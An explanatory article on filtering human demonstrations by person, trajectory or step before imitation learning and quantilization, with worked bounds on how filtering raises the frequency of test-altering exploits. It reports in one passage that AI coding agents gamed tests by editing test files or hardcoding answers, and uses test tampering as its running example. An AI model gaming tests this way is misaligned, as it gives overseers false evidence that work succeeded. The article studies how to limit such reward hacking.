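# Filtering Human Demonstrations by Person, by Trajectory or by Step

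## What is being filtered, and why would anyone filter it?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an AI system to act as people did in records of them doing a task. The developer does not have to specify what makes a result good. But people make mistakes, some are much better at the task than others, and a few cheat, so developers tend to clean the records first. They can exclude all of a person's records, discard a whole attempt or reject a single action. Each choice gives the model a different sample of human behaviour, and the difference matters most when another system then selects from the imitated behaviour by score.

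Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), a study of robot training data, describes it as fitting a function from what the person observed to what the person did. The model predicts an action for each situation, and training adjusts that prediction towards the recorded action. The result is an imitator, a model that reproduces the actions in whatever data the developer kept. Training does not separate good actions from bad ones, so if one recorded action in twenty is a blunder, a well-trained imitator will blunder about one time in twenty.

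A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour serves as training data. Each demonstrator produces trajectories, and a trajectory is the record of one attempt at the task from start to finish. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, writes a trajectory as a list of pairs, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, where s is the situation and a is the action taken in it. Each pair is a step.

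If a company records its staff repairing faults in its software, each employee is a demonstrator, each repair is a trajectory, and the edits and commands within it are the steps. Meta ran a similar programme in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company collected employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to help train AI models in ordinary computer use, then suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal data leak. From June, employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, which let the demonstrators do a small amount of filtering themselves.

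The company in the scenario also wants to judge repairs automatically. Software teams write tests, small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should, so the obvious score is whether all tests pass. This score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants, which is working software. An exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy without achieving what the proxy stands for. Here the exploit is to change a test so that it passes without fixing the fault.

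*SpecBench* (2026) points out that when passing tests is the only feedback, an AI coding agent can write code that passes without meeting the developer's intent. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment where agents could easily edit the test files or hardcode the expected answers, and they saw both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly game the tests. Human developers can do something similar. Common testing tools let them switch off a failing test with a one-word annotation, and *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* suggests that they may do so to meet a release deadline, though it notes that there is little evidence on how common this is. But a developer who removes a feature should also remove its tests, so the same edit can be honest work in one repair and cheating in another. This will make the cheating hard to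 filter out.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to systems that search for the highest possible score. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's summary of the proposal, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by a score. The base distribution might be the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. In the software company, the imitator would supply the base distribution by proposing each repair about as often as the staff would make it. The proxy would rank the proposals, and the quantilizer would pick one at random from, say, the top tenth.

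With q = 1 this is plain imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches picking the highest-scoring option in the base distribution. A value in between is meant to do better than the average person while staying close to what people do.

The guarantee takes a few lines to prove. Write D(x) for the probability of option x in the base distribution, where an option is a whole repair, and Q(x) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer takes options from the top of the ranking until they hold a share q of the total probability, drops the rest, and scales up what remains so that it sums to one. Scaling a share q up to one means dividing by q. So an option above the cut-off has Q(x) = D(x)/q, an option below it has Q(x) = 0, and an option that straddles the cut-off lands somewhere in between. For every option, then:

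Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now let C(x) be the hidden cost of option x, meaning the harm that the proxy misses. Assume that this cost is never negative, and that the base distribution has expected hidden cost k, so that Σ D(x)C(x) = k. Then:

Σ Q(x)C(x) ≤ Σ (D(x)/q)C(x) = k/q

Suppose one repair in a thousand alters a test, at a cost of 1, and the other 999 have no hidden cost. Then k = 0.001, and with q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. It reaches this bound only if the bad repair ranks in the top hundred, in which case the quantilizer picks it one time in a hundred. A system that always took the top-ranked repair would pick the bad one every time if it ranked first.

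The proxy in this scenario is crude. Each repair either passes all the tests or does not, so hundreds tie for first place. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows any ordering among ties, and the bound holds whichever one the designer uses. If 600 of the thousand repairs pass, including the bad one, and the quantilizer breaks ties at random, it picks the bad repair one time in 600. The expected cost is then about 0.0017, well within the bound.

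The bound on expected cost depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. Without it, a base distribution could look harmless on average because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey shows that if hidden benefits of at most size c are possible, the bound loosens from k/q to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. At q = 0.1 that is 10k + 9c, so even modest hidden benefits can make the bound much larger than the original 10k. If neither benefits nor harms have a limit, only plain imitation (q = 1) keeps a guarantee. For software repairs the original assumption seems tolerable, because a repair that passes its tests can be much worse than it looks but is seldom much better.

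### Why the base distribution matters, and why people clean it

The proof takes k as given and limits how much worse things can get, but it doesn't show that k is small. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random choice is very likely safe even if nobody has checked each apple. If one apple in ten is rotten, k = 0.1, and at q = 0.1 the bound is 1, so every apple in the top tenth could be rotten. MIRI likewise says that the quantilizer depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

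Carey's reason for hoping that human demonstrations have a low k is that a teacher who leaves something important out of the proxy should at least show it in the demonstrations. The company's proxy doesn't prohibit tampering with the tests, which is tolerable as long as its staff rarely do it. If they tamper every Friday afternoon, the demonstrations teach tampering and the proxy rewards it.

The frequency of an exploit in the base also affects how easily selection will find it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about best-of-n, a cruder relative of quantilization that draws n candidates from the base and returns the one with the highest score. If an exploit appears once in a thousand outputs, a hundred draws will include it at least once about 10% of the time, and a thousand draws about 63% of the time. If its base probability is exactly zero, no number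 of draws will find it. This is a good argument for filtering, but clean records don't guarantee a probability of zero. As Carey notes, the system learns from a sample of human behaviour and only approximates the distribution in the theorem, so an imitator can still produce things that no demonstrator did.

Raw human demonstrations contain many faults that people may want to filter out. Some are slips, such as when a competent developer runs a command in the wrong folder and undoes it a minute later, and others come from low skill. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) lists human error and operators' uneven skill among the things that spoil records of people steering robots by remote control, and *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* cites earlier work that found large differences between operators.

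Some contributors also act in bad faith. Scale AI pays contractors to produce and label training data. Futurism, drawing on internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reported that contributors to a Scale AI programme for Google flooded it with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, wrong information and text generated with GPT. This was written material, not recorded trajectories, but the machine-generated part would be a particular problem for a quantilizer. A base distribution that includes a chatbot's output is no longer purely human behaviour, and the hope that people rarely do terrible things doesn't apply to that output.

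Filtering can improve performance. *Learning from the Best* (2026) kept the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations of a robot task called Transport and got a 16% higher success rate. People who filter demonstrations mostly want a robot that succeeds more often, and *CUPID* defines the problem as finding the data that make the trained system perform best. Someone who needs a base distribution for a quantilizer instead wants data that have low hidden cost and otherwise stay close to what people do. These goals can conflict. If success means that the tests pass, a data set full of skilfully altered tests would rate highly for performance despite its hidden cost.

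### Person, trajectory, step

The unit of filtering is whatever the developer keeps or removes as a whole.

Filtering by demonstrator means keeping or removing everything that a person produced. The evidence is usually a track record, such as past results, a qualifying test or a supervisor's opinion. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes exposed company documents that sorted contractors into high quality, low quality and cheating, and marked some as banned by mistake. A mistaken ban throws out all of a person's good work. If the person is kept, every slip they made and every test they altered stays in the data too.

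A trajectory filter keeps or discards whole attempts, usually based on how they ended. The software company might keep each repair that finished with all tests passing and discard the others, regardless of who made them. Training on the remaining repairs is called success conditioning, which means imitating only the actions found in trajectories that met a success criterion. The filter is easy to apply because a computer can run the tests. However, *Learning from the Best* argues that filters based on success or length do not separate good successes from mediocre ones. A repair that made six mistakes before passing goes into the data with all six.

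Filtering by step means judging each action by itself. A reviewer, either a person or another model, reads through a repair and rejects individual steps, such as an edit that altered a test or a command that wiped a folder. Deleting a rejected step can make later steps confusing, since the record might then show someone restoring a folder but not the command that wiped it. The usual remedy is step masking, which keeps the rejected step in the record as context but does not train the imitator to reproduce it. Reviewing every step is laborious. *UFT* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, calls the cost of preparing step-by-step feedback the main drawback of supervising the process and not just the outcome, though it also mentions work that avoids this cost by learning step scores from final outcomes.

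The unit that a filter keeps or drops can be at a different level from its signal, which is the evidence it uses to decide. The signal in *Quality over Quantity* is an estimate of how each single step affects the trained robot's performance. These scores were noisy, and choosing single steps by them gave a redundant set that left much of the range of situations uncovered. The paper therefore made the whole trajectory its unit, adding up the step scores within each trajectory to decide whether to keep it.

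The same separation applies to the altered test. If a monitoring tool flags every edit to a test file, the company could mask the flagged edit, drop the repair that contains it, or exclude the developer who made it. These options use the same evidence but produce quite different data sets. The same unit can also be combined with many signals. Robotics researchers have scored whole demonstrations by smoothness and by how unusual they look, and *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* criticizes the lack of a controlled comparison of whether such signals identify harmful demonstrations or merely unusual ones. *CUPID* found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. A filter may therefore fail because of its signal rather than its unit, and changing both in the same experiment makes it impossible to tell which was responsible.

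### Selecting before the selection

Filters remove more than bad demonstrations, which complicates their use. Filtering is itself a selection, and it happens before the quantilizer makes its own.

Some papers on language models explicitly describe imitating only the successes as a way to optimize reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that removing failed trajectories and imitating the rest is a form of reward-weighted training, in which each trajectory counts in proportion to its original frequency times its reward, and failures have zero weight. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects the practice to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Its proof rewrites the new model's success rate as an average over the old data, where each success has a weight u, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Since u is always at least 1 + log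 u, the success rate is at least a constant plus a term that grows as the new model gives the recorded successes more probability. Imitation raises that probability, so training on the successes raises a lower bound on the success rate, whether or not the developer thinks of it as optimization.

Carey's version of the quantilizer, which he tested on records of human game play, is a trajectory filter. It ranks the demonstrations by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and imitates those. If a developer has already kept only the better half of the trajectories by the same score, a 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top tenth of that half, which is the top twentieth of the original set. An option can then become up to 20 times as likely as it was among the staff, while the designer believes the limit is 10.

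Whether this does harm depends on whether the filter raises or lowers k. In the earlier example of a thousand repairs, 600 pass, and one of those 600 has an altered test. Keeping only the repairs that pass removes 400 honest failures and leaves the exploit in, so k rises from 0.001 to about 0.0017, and the bound at q = 0.1 rises from 0.01 to about 0.017. If a reviewer instead reads the repairs, recognises the altered test and discards that trajectory, k in the retained records is zero. Both filters work on whole trajectories, but the first makes the data worse because the exploit passes the check that the filter relies on.

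## How far does each unit of filtering move the data from what people did?

When the company dropped the 400 repairs that failed their tests, the repair that altered a test went from one in 1,000 to one in 600, making it 1.67 times as common. This factor is the density ratio, a trajectory's probability after filtering divided by its probability before. If no trajectory has a density ratio above r, filtering can multiply the expected hidden cost by at most r, by the same argument used for the quantilizer's bound. For a filter on people or whole trajectories, the largest possible ratio depends only on the share of the data kept. For a filter on steps, it also depends on the task's length and can become enormous.

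### A model of the records

Picking a random record from the company's files is like first picking a demonstrator i with probability w_i, that person's share of all the trajectories, and then picking a trajectory from the range that person tends to produce. Someone who made 50 of the 1,000 repairs has w_i = 0.05, and the weights of all the staff add up to one.

A demonstrator's policy, π_i(a|s), is the probability that person i takes action a in situation s. The environment then determines what happens next, with probability T(s′|s,a). When a developer edits a line of code, the policy covers the choice of edit and the environment covers whether the program still runs afterwards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, write the probability of a whole history as a product of terms like these. Leaving out their terms for reward,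 person i produces the trajectory τ with probability:

P_i(τ) = P(s₀) × π_i(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π_i(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The raw data are then a weighted average over people, which statisticians call a mixture:

D(τ) = Σ w_i P_i(τ)

### Keeping some people or some trajectories

Suppose the company keeps a set S of its staff and removes everyone else. Write w(S) for the combined weight of the people it keeps. Their trajectories made up a share w(S) of the data and now make up all of it, so the new distribution is:

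D_S(τ) = Σ (over i in S) w_i P_i(τ) / w(S) ≤ D(τ)/w(S)

The inequality holds because the sum leaves out some of the terms in D(τ), and none of those terms is negative. The density ratio is therefore at most 1/w(S). If the company keeps people who made half the repairs, no repair becomes more than twice as likely. If it removes one of 20 equal contributors, the limit is 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

A trajectory reaches this limit only if none of the removed people would ever produce it. In general, the ratio is the probability that a kept person produced the trajectory, divided by w(S). If the company keeps half its staff, and that half did 60% of the repairs of a certain kind, those repairs become 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as common. If everyone works in the same way, removing half the staff shrinks the data set but doesn't change the distribution.

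If a trajectory filter keeps a share p of the trajectories, the probability of each one it keeps rises from D(τ) to D(τ)/p, and that of each one it drops falls to zero. The largest ratio of new to old probability is 1/p, which is 2 when the filter keeps half. This matches the formula for person filters because a person filter is a trajectory filter that selects only by the name on the record. But a filter on outcomes multiplies the probability of every trajectory it keeps by the full 1/p, while a person filter multiplies most of them by less, unless the people it removes behave very differently from the rest.

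Filtering trajectories also changes the mix of people. Suppose Ann and Ben each made half the repairs, and 90% of Ann's pass the tests but only 30% of Ben's do. Overall, 60% pass. Ann's share of the retained data is 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 75%, and Ben's is 25%. This is the same mix the company would get by keeping all of Ann's repairs and dropping two thirds of Ben's.

### Accepting single steps

For simplicity, suppose all the records come from one demonstrator with policy π. For a step filter, let z(s) be the share of the demonstrator's actions in situation s that the reviewer accepts. An imitator that learns perfectly from the accepted actions has policy π′, where π′(a|s) = π(a|s)/z(s) for accepted actions and 0 for rejected ones.

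The filter changes how the imitator acts but not how the environment responds, so the environment terms are the same before and after and they cancel. For a trajectory made up entirely of accepted actions, what remains is:

D′(τ)/D(τ) = 1/z(s₀) × 1/z(s₁) × 1/z(s₂) × …

The ratio is a product with one factor for each step. If the reviewer accepts half the actions at each of 10 steps, the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the reviewer rejects only 5% of the actions at each step, the ratio is 1/0.95¹⁰, or about 1.67, over 10 steps and 1/0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 169, over 100 steps.

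The following table applies these ratios to the cost bound, using the earlier figures of k = 0.001 and a harm of 1 for an altered test. The last column divides the bound by q = 0.1, for a quantilizer that uses the filtered data as its base distribution.

| Filter | Largest density ratio | Bound on expected hidden cost | Bound after a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
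| Keep half the people | 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Keep half the trajectories | 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Reject 5% of actions, 10 steps | 1.67 | 0.0017 | 0.017 |
| Reject 5% of actions, 100 steps | 169 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Reject half the actions, 10 steps | 1,024 | 1.02 | 10.2 |

No repair in this example does more harm than 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out.

A case this bad can occur. Suppose a developer is equally likely to choose either of two actions at each of 10 steps, and the reviewer accepts only one of the two each time. The path made up of accepted actions occurs in one raw attempt out of 1,024, but the imitator follows it every time. If that path is the exploit, filtering raises the exploit's probability from just under 0.001 to 1.

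Rejecting half of all actions is much stricter than dropping half of all trajectories, so it helps to compare the two units of filtering using the same verdicts. Suppose a reviewer rejects 5% of the actions in every situation, and a company is filtering demonstrations of ten-step repairs. If the company drops every repair that contains a rejected step, about 60% of repairs survive, and each becomes 1.67 times as likely. If it instead masks the rejected steps and trains on the other 95%, the imitator ends up with exactly the same distribution, because it never takes a rejected step and every repair without one again becomes 1.67 times as likely. With 100 steps, the imitator trained on masked data would work to a standard that the demonstrator reaches about once in 169 attempts, even though the filter would still remove only 5% of the data.

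At a rejection rate of 5%, a step filter exceeds the factor of 2 at the 14th step. To stay below 2 over 100 steps, the reviewer could reject at most about 0.7% of actions.

The two methods match exactly only if the reviewer is equally strict everywhere. Suppose half of all repairs take an easy route, where the reviewer accepts every action, and half take a hard route, which has one step where the reviewer rejects half the actions. Dropping every repair with a rejected step leaves two easy repairs for each hard one. Masking only the rejected steps keeps the routes at half each, because the reviewer accepted the choice of the hard route. In this example, masking better preserves what people chose to attempt, although its largest ratio is higher (2, against 1.33 for dropping repairs).

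The step bound is also hard to estimate in practice. The company can find w(S) and p by counting records, but z(s) is a separate number for each situation. In a long task, most exact situations occur only once, so the records show a single action that the reviewer either accepted or rejected. The overall rejection rate is not a good substitute. If a reviewer of ten-step repairs rejects 5% of actions at every step, the ratio is 1.67. If the reviewer instead rejects half the actions at one step and none elsewhere, the overall rate is still 5% but the ratio is 2. The gap can be much larger over longer tasks.

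### Three senses of "faithful"

The density ratio measures how much frequencies change, but data can be faithful to human behaviour in several senses. The first requires only that a person took each action in the context where it appears. The second requires that each trajectory happened from start to finish. The third requires that trajectories occur as often as the people in the data would produce them.

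Excluding demonstrators preserves all three. The data left is an ordinary sample of how the remaining people work, with their slips and failures in the usual proportions, though it may not represent the whole staff well.

A trajectory filter preserves the actions and the complete trajectories but changes their frequencies. Every retained repair happened, but someone who fails seven times out of ten now seems never to fail. This matters for a quantilizer because the hope that k is small depends on those frequencies. If the company knows p, it can still bound the damage by multiplying k by 1/p. That bound applies to the retained records, but an imitator trained on them can exceed it where luck decided which attempts succeeded, because it learns the same actions but may not have the same luck.

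A step filter preserves only the link between an action and its context, and only when used with step masking. The accepted actions may not form a sequence that any person carried out from start to finish.

### A trajectory that nobody produced

Suppose Ann likes to switch off a failing test while she looks for the fault. After fixing the fault, she runs a command that switches the test back on and submits the repair. Ben never touches the tests, so after fixing a fault he runs a command that only submits the repair. Both work honestly, and each made half the repairs.

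Suppose a reviewer treats switching off a test early on as normal debugging but rejects any change to a test after the fix, since late changes are a common sign of cheating. The reviewer accepts Ann's first step and rejects her last. The imitator sees only the file it is editing, so it can't tell whether a repair began Ann's way or Ben's. Half the time it starts like Ann, by switching off the test. At the end, its only accepted example is Ben's, so it submits. It now submits half of its repairs with a test switched off, which neither Ann nor Ben ever did.

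Each action it copied was acceptable for a person to do in what looked like the same situation. But the combination has zero probability under D, so its density ratio is infinite. Carey proves that if hidden harms can be of any size, there is no lower limit on the performance of a strategy with any chance of picking an option that has zero probability in the demonstrations. The small k in the demonstrations gives no information about an option that never appears in them.

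New combinations can also be improvements. Ann might make careless edits and then check them thoroughly, while Ben edits carefully and skips the check. If the reviewer rejects the careless edits and the skipped checks, the imitator will learn to edit carefully and then check, and it will be better than either of them. This kind of recombination, which also produced the disabled test, is a large part of the appeal of step filtering.

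Even without the filter, the imitator would start like Ann half the time and, independently, finish like Ben half the time, so a quarter of its repairs would go out with the test off. The standard training method causes this. *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) explains that the usual objective breaks the log-probability of a trajectory into a sum over its steps by assuming that the policy has no memory. Each action then depends only on the current situation, and it makes no difference to training which steps came from the same person.

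An imitator of pooled data therefore mixes people within a single trajectory, unless it conditions on the history. Person filtering retains records that are faithful in all three senses, but a memoryless imitator trained on several people's records may not be faithful. If the imitator conditions on everything that has happened so far, then after an early step typical of Ann, such as switching off a test, it will finish the repair the way she does. A perfect imitator that conditions on the history reproduces the mixture D exactly, so the derivation for step filters holds for many people as well as for one, with the history in place of the situation.

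Including the history doesn't fix the filtered example, though. After a test has been off and the fault is fixed, the only recorded action is Ann's final command, which the reviewer rejected. So z = 0 for that history, and the formula divides by zero. The imitator still has to do something, and the most similar accepted example is Ben submitting. Masking a bad action leaves the imitator without an example to follow if the records contain no good action for the same situation.

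### Distance is not the same as harm

The bounds describe the worst case, in which the filter favours the trajectories that do harm. A step filter aimed at the harmful act makes those trajectories less likely. Suppose one repair in ten reaches a point where a test still fails, and one developer in a hundred then alters the test, so that k is again 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the reviewer rejects exactly those edits, z = 0.99 at that point and 1 everywhere else, so no trajectory becomes more than about 1.01 times as likely. If altered tests were the only hidden harm, the expected hidden cost falls to zero, or to about 0.0001 if the reviewer catches nine of these edits in ten.

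Step filtering can move the data less than the other methods do if rejections are rare and aimed at known harm. It can also move the data by far the most, if a reviewer rejects whatever looks mediocre at every step of a long task and an exploit is among the things that look good. In that case the density ratio is worth worrying about, because the developer doesn't know in advance which trajectories the filter favours.

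### One guarantee for the whole task, or one for each step

The same multiplication applies to a quantilizer that chooses anew at every step. Picking from the top tenth of actions is a step filter with z = 0.1, so over ten steps the largest density ratio is 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A quantilizer that picks once from the top tenth of complete repairs has a largest ratio of 10. To stay within that limit, a quantilizer that chooses at every step would have to pick from the top 79% of actions in a ten-step task, and from the top 98% in a 100-step task, which is close to plain imitation.

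For this reason, Carey treats each option in a multi-step task as a whole policy and scores it by its return over a complete episode. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the multiplying ratios are one possible cause.

If ten decisions are separate tasks, with nothing in one affecting the next, and their hidden costs add up, then quantilizing each decision multiplies its expected cost, and therefore the total, by at most 1/q. The multiplier can reach the billions only when harm depends on a combination of actions, or when early actions lead to situations that people rarely enter. Software repair has both problems. For example, switching off a test is harmless until somebody submits the code.

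The researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version of quantilization for decisions that do affect each other. Her *computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) compares policies by how often they lead to each situation, with later visits counting for less. Write v(s) for how often the new policy visits situation s, and h(s) for how often a reference policy does, such as a human's. The method picks the policy that maximizes:

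expected reward − η × (the largest value of v(s)/h(s))

The number η sets how heavily to penalize departures from the reference policy. The penalty is again a density ratio, but for situations instead of trajectories. It should be the largest ratio because that covers the worst case, in which an adversary can attach hidden harm to any situations as long as the reference policy's expected harm stays within a fixed limit. The adversary would cause the most harm by putting all of it on the situation whose frequency rose the most. If the reference policy has expected harm k, the new policy has at most k times the largest ratio, by the same one-line proof as for the original quantilizer.

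Unlike the original, this policy can't simply take the top share of situations, because it has to be able to reach them. Its visits to each situation must match the starts and arrivals that the environment allows. Kosoy writes these requirements as linear constraints, along with one that forbids any situation the reference policy never visits. A computer can then find an exact solution in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. But the method needs a complete list of situations and the probability of every transition between them, which nobody has for a large piece of software.

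If the final situation in the ten-step task can be reached only by ten accepted actions in a row, people who choose the accepted action half the time get there once in 1,024 attempts. A policy that takes the accepted action at every step gets there every time, so its ratio is 1,024 and the penalty is 1,024η. A limit of 2 at each step allows this policy, because the limit starts again at every step. A total limit of 2 covers the whole task, so a policy under it could take the accepted action at the first step and imitate people for the other nine, or lean slightly towards accepted actions throughout.

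Kosoy's guarantee covers harm that can be assigned to individual situations and added up over time. It would not cover the disabled test if the description of a situation left out whether the test was on. A limit on the density ratio of whole trajectories is stronger, because it also covers harm that comes from a combination of steps.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents to maximize a proxy while penalizing them for straying from a base policy. They compared a penalty on changes in the choice of actions with one on changes in the situations and actions that the agent encounters over time. The settings included traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and training a language model on human feedback. The penalty on situations and actions led to better true performance in every setting, while the penalty on action choices was hard to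 tune in some, where it either failed to stop the agent from exploiting the proxy or prevented useful improvement. This supports measuring change over the whole task, although the experiments trained AI agents and did not filter human records.

Even a well-chosen measure of distance can't always separate an exploit from an improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. It looked for a weight on the distance penalty that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that exploited the proxy reward. In many cases there was none. For example, suppose that the improvement gains 10 points of proxy reward at a distance of 5 from the safe policy, and the exploit gains 20 at a distance of 8. No weight works, because it would have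 to be above 10/3 for the improvement to beat the exploit and below 2 for it to beat the safe policy.

Choosing among whole policies doesn't make k small either. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with one situation where the observed reward is falsely high, and many ways to enter and leave it. Many policies then score well by passing through that situation, so a random draw from the top scorers usually picks one of them. They therefore require the policies in the draw to get their reward from different situations. A human base distribution partly solves the problem because it weights options by how often people take them. If staff use each of fifty ways to alter a test once in 50,000 repairs, together these make up one repair in 1,000, and the bound treats them the same as a single exploit of that frequency.

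## What happens when whole demonstrators are excluded?

Excluding people usually changes the data only mildly, so the hard part is choosing whom to exclude. The company wants to know how skilled and honest each developer is, but it can only see how their past work turned out. Even correctly excluding weak developers removes some useful material that strong developers' records lack.

### Choosing whom to keep

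The company can choose people by a rating, a track record or a separate skill test, or it can estimate their skill from the demonstrations. Chess sites use ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses by amounts that depend on the opponent's strength. A software company is more likely to have a track record, such as the share of each person's repairs that passed tests.

A short track record is mostly luck. Suppose 20 developers are equally skilled, and each of their repairs has a 60% chance of passing. After ten repairs each, there is a 61% chance that at least one developer has passed nine or more, and a 68% chance that at least one has passed three or fewer. If the company excludes the developer with the fewest passes, it loses someone who was unlucky but is as skilled as the others.

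Luck averages out as the record gets longer. If a person's true pass rate is p, the typical error in a record of n repairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.6 this is about 15 percentage points after 10 repairs, 7 after 50 and 3 after 250. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how much true pass rates differ between developers. If their standard deviation is 10 points, skill accounts for about 30% of the variance in the records after 10 repairs, 68% after 50 and 92% after 250. If a developer scores 20 points above average over 10 repairs, the best guess is therefore that their true pass rate is about 6 points above average.

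More data doesn't correct a ranking of people who get different work. Suppose Clara passes 90% of easy repairs and 50% of hard ones, while Dan passes 80% and 40%. Clara is better at both, but if her manager gives her hard repairs 80% of the time and Dan gets easy ones 80% of the time, she passes 58% overall and he passes 72%. Longer records only make the wrong ranking look more certain. More data also doesn't correct for habits that raise the score, such as altering tests, because they inflate the record a little every time.

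Giving everyone the same separate skill test solves the problem of unequal assignments. But these tests tend to be short, so luck again affects the scores. People also know they are being watched, so a developer who alters software tests in everyday work is unlikely to do it during a skill test.

Long records also go out of date. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a report on more than 200,000 hours of robot data collection, followed six remote robot operators. Over five to seven weeks, their output rose from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030, or 2 to 4.5 times their initial level. A company that averaged over the whole period would underrate all six, especially the fastest learners.

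Finally, a record of successes may not show how people succeeded. In the same report, robots trained on successful demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length. Some methods also work for people but not for the robots that imitate them. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a person who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, where it may slip out of a robot's grip. Even experts can find such demonstrations hard to spot, according to the paper.

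### Better, adequate and worse operators

The best-known comparison of demonstrators by skill is robomimic, a set of robot tasks and human demonstrations. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, used demonstrations from six people who steered simulated robot arms remotely: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Each person recorded 50 demonstrations per task on the same several tasks, so unequal assignments do not affect the comparison. For reference, one experienced operator also recorded 200 demonstrations of each task.

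In the Square task, the arm must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The researchers trained imitators on different groups of operators and measured how often each imitator succeeded. One kind of imitator used plain behaviour cloning and acted only on the current situation. The other had a recurrent neural network, which gave it a memory by carrying forward a summary of earlier steps.

| Operators kept | Demonstrations | Success without memory | Success with memory |
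|---|---|---|---|
| Worse two | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate two | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better two | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and adequate | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Adequate and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Whether excluding demonstrators helped depended on whether the imitator had memory. Dropping the worse pair from a group made up of the better and worse pairs raised success from 46.7% to 58.7% without memory, but lowered it from 73.3% to 66.0% with memory. The imitator with memory did better with all six demonstrators than with any smaller group tested, and keeping only the better pair lowered its success by 12 points. These figures are averages over three training runs that often differed by several points, so the smaller gaps in the table don't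 mean much.

A likely explanation is that imitators without memory mix different people's approaches within a trajectory. Consistent with this, memory added about 5 points with one operator's data and 25 points with data from all six.

Excluding people also shrinks the data set, so comparing groups of the same size is fairer. With 200 demonstrations, policies with memory did almost equally well whether the better pair of operators was combined with the worse pair (73.3%) or the adequate pair (74.0%). Without memory, the difference was 10 points. The single experienced operator's 200 demonstrations beat both combinations, but that operator was both skilled and consistent, and the experiment can't separate the effects of skill and consistency.

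If a company has a fixed archive, losing data is part of the effect of excluding demonstrators. If it can spend the money it saves on more demonstrations from its best people, comparisons between datasets of equal size are more relevant. In both cases, the results cover only task success. Nobody measured hidden harms, and keeping only the better pair of demonstrators could have made any of their trajectories up to three times as likely.

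### Estimating skill from the data

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) proposed ILEED in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. The method only requires a record of which person produced each trajectory, not ratings or test results.

ILEED gives each situation s a vector f(s), a list of numbers for how much each of several skills matters there. Each person i gets a vector ωᵢ for how good they are at those skills. The inner product of the two multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then turns this sum into an expertise level between 0 and 1:

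ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

The expertise level determines how closely the person follows an ideal policy π*. If there are |A| possible actions, person i takes action a with probability:

πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s))/|A|

A person with an expertise of 1 acts ideally, and one with an expertise of 0 picks actions at random. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, low expertise instead widens the spread around the ideal action. Training estimates f, ω and π* together by making the recorded actions as probable as possible, and the resulting π* becomes the imitator.

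The paper gives a small example with two people and three actions. In one situation, the ideal policy takes the third action 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The second person follows this policy, while the first takes the third action only 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. Plain cloning averages the two people and takes the third action 60% of the time. ILEED can recover the ideal 80% by giving the first person an expertise of 1/7 in this situation, since 1/7 × 0.8 + 6/7 × 1/3 = 0.4. It uses the two people's actions in other situations to infer which of them is more expert in this one.

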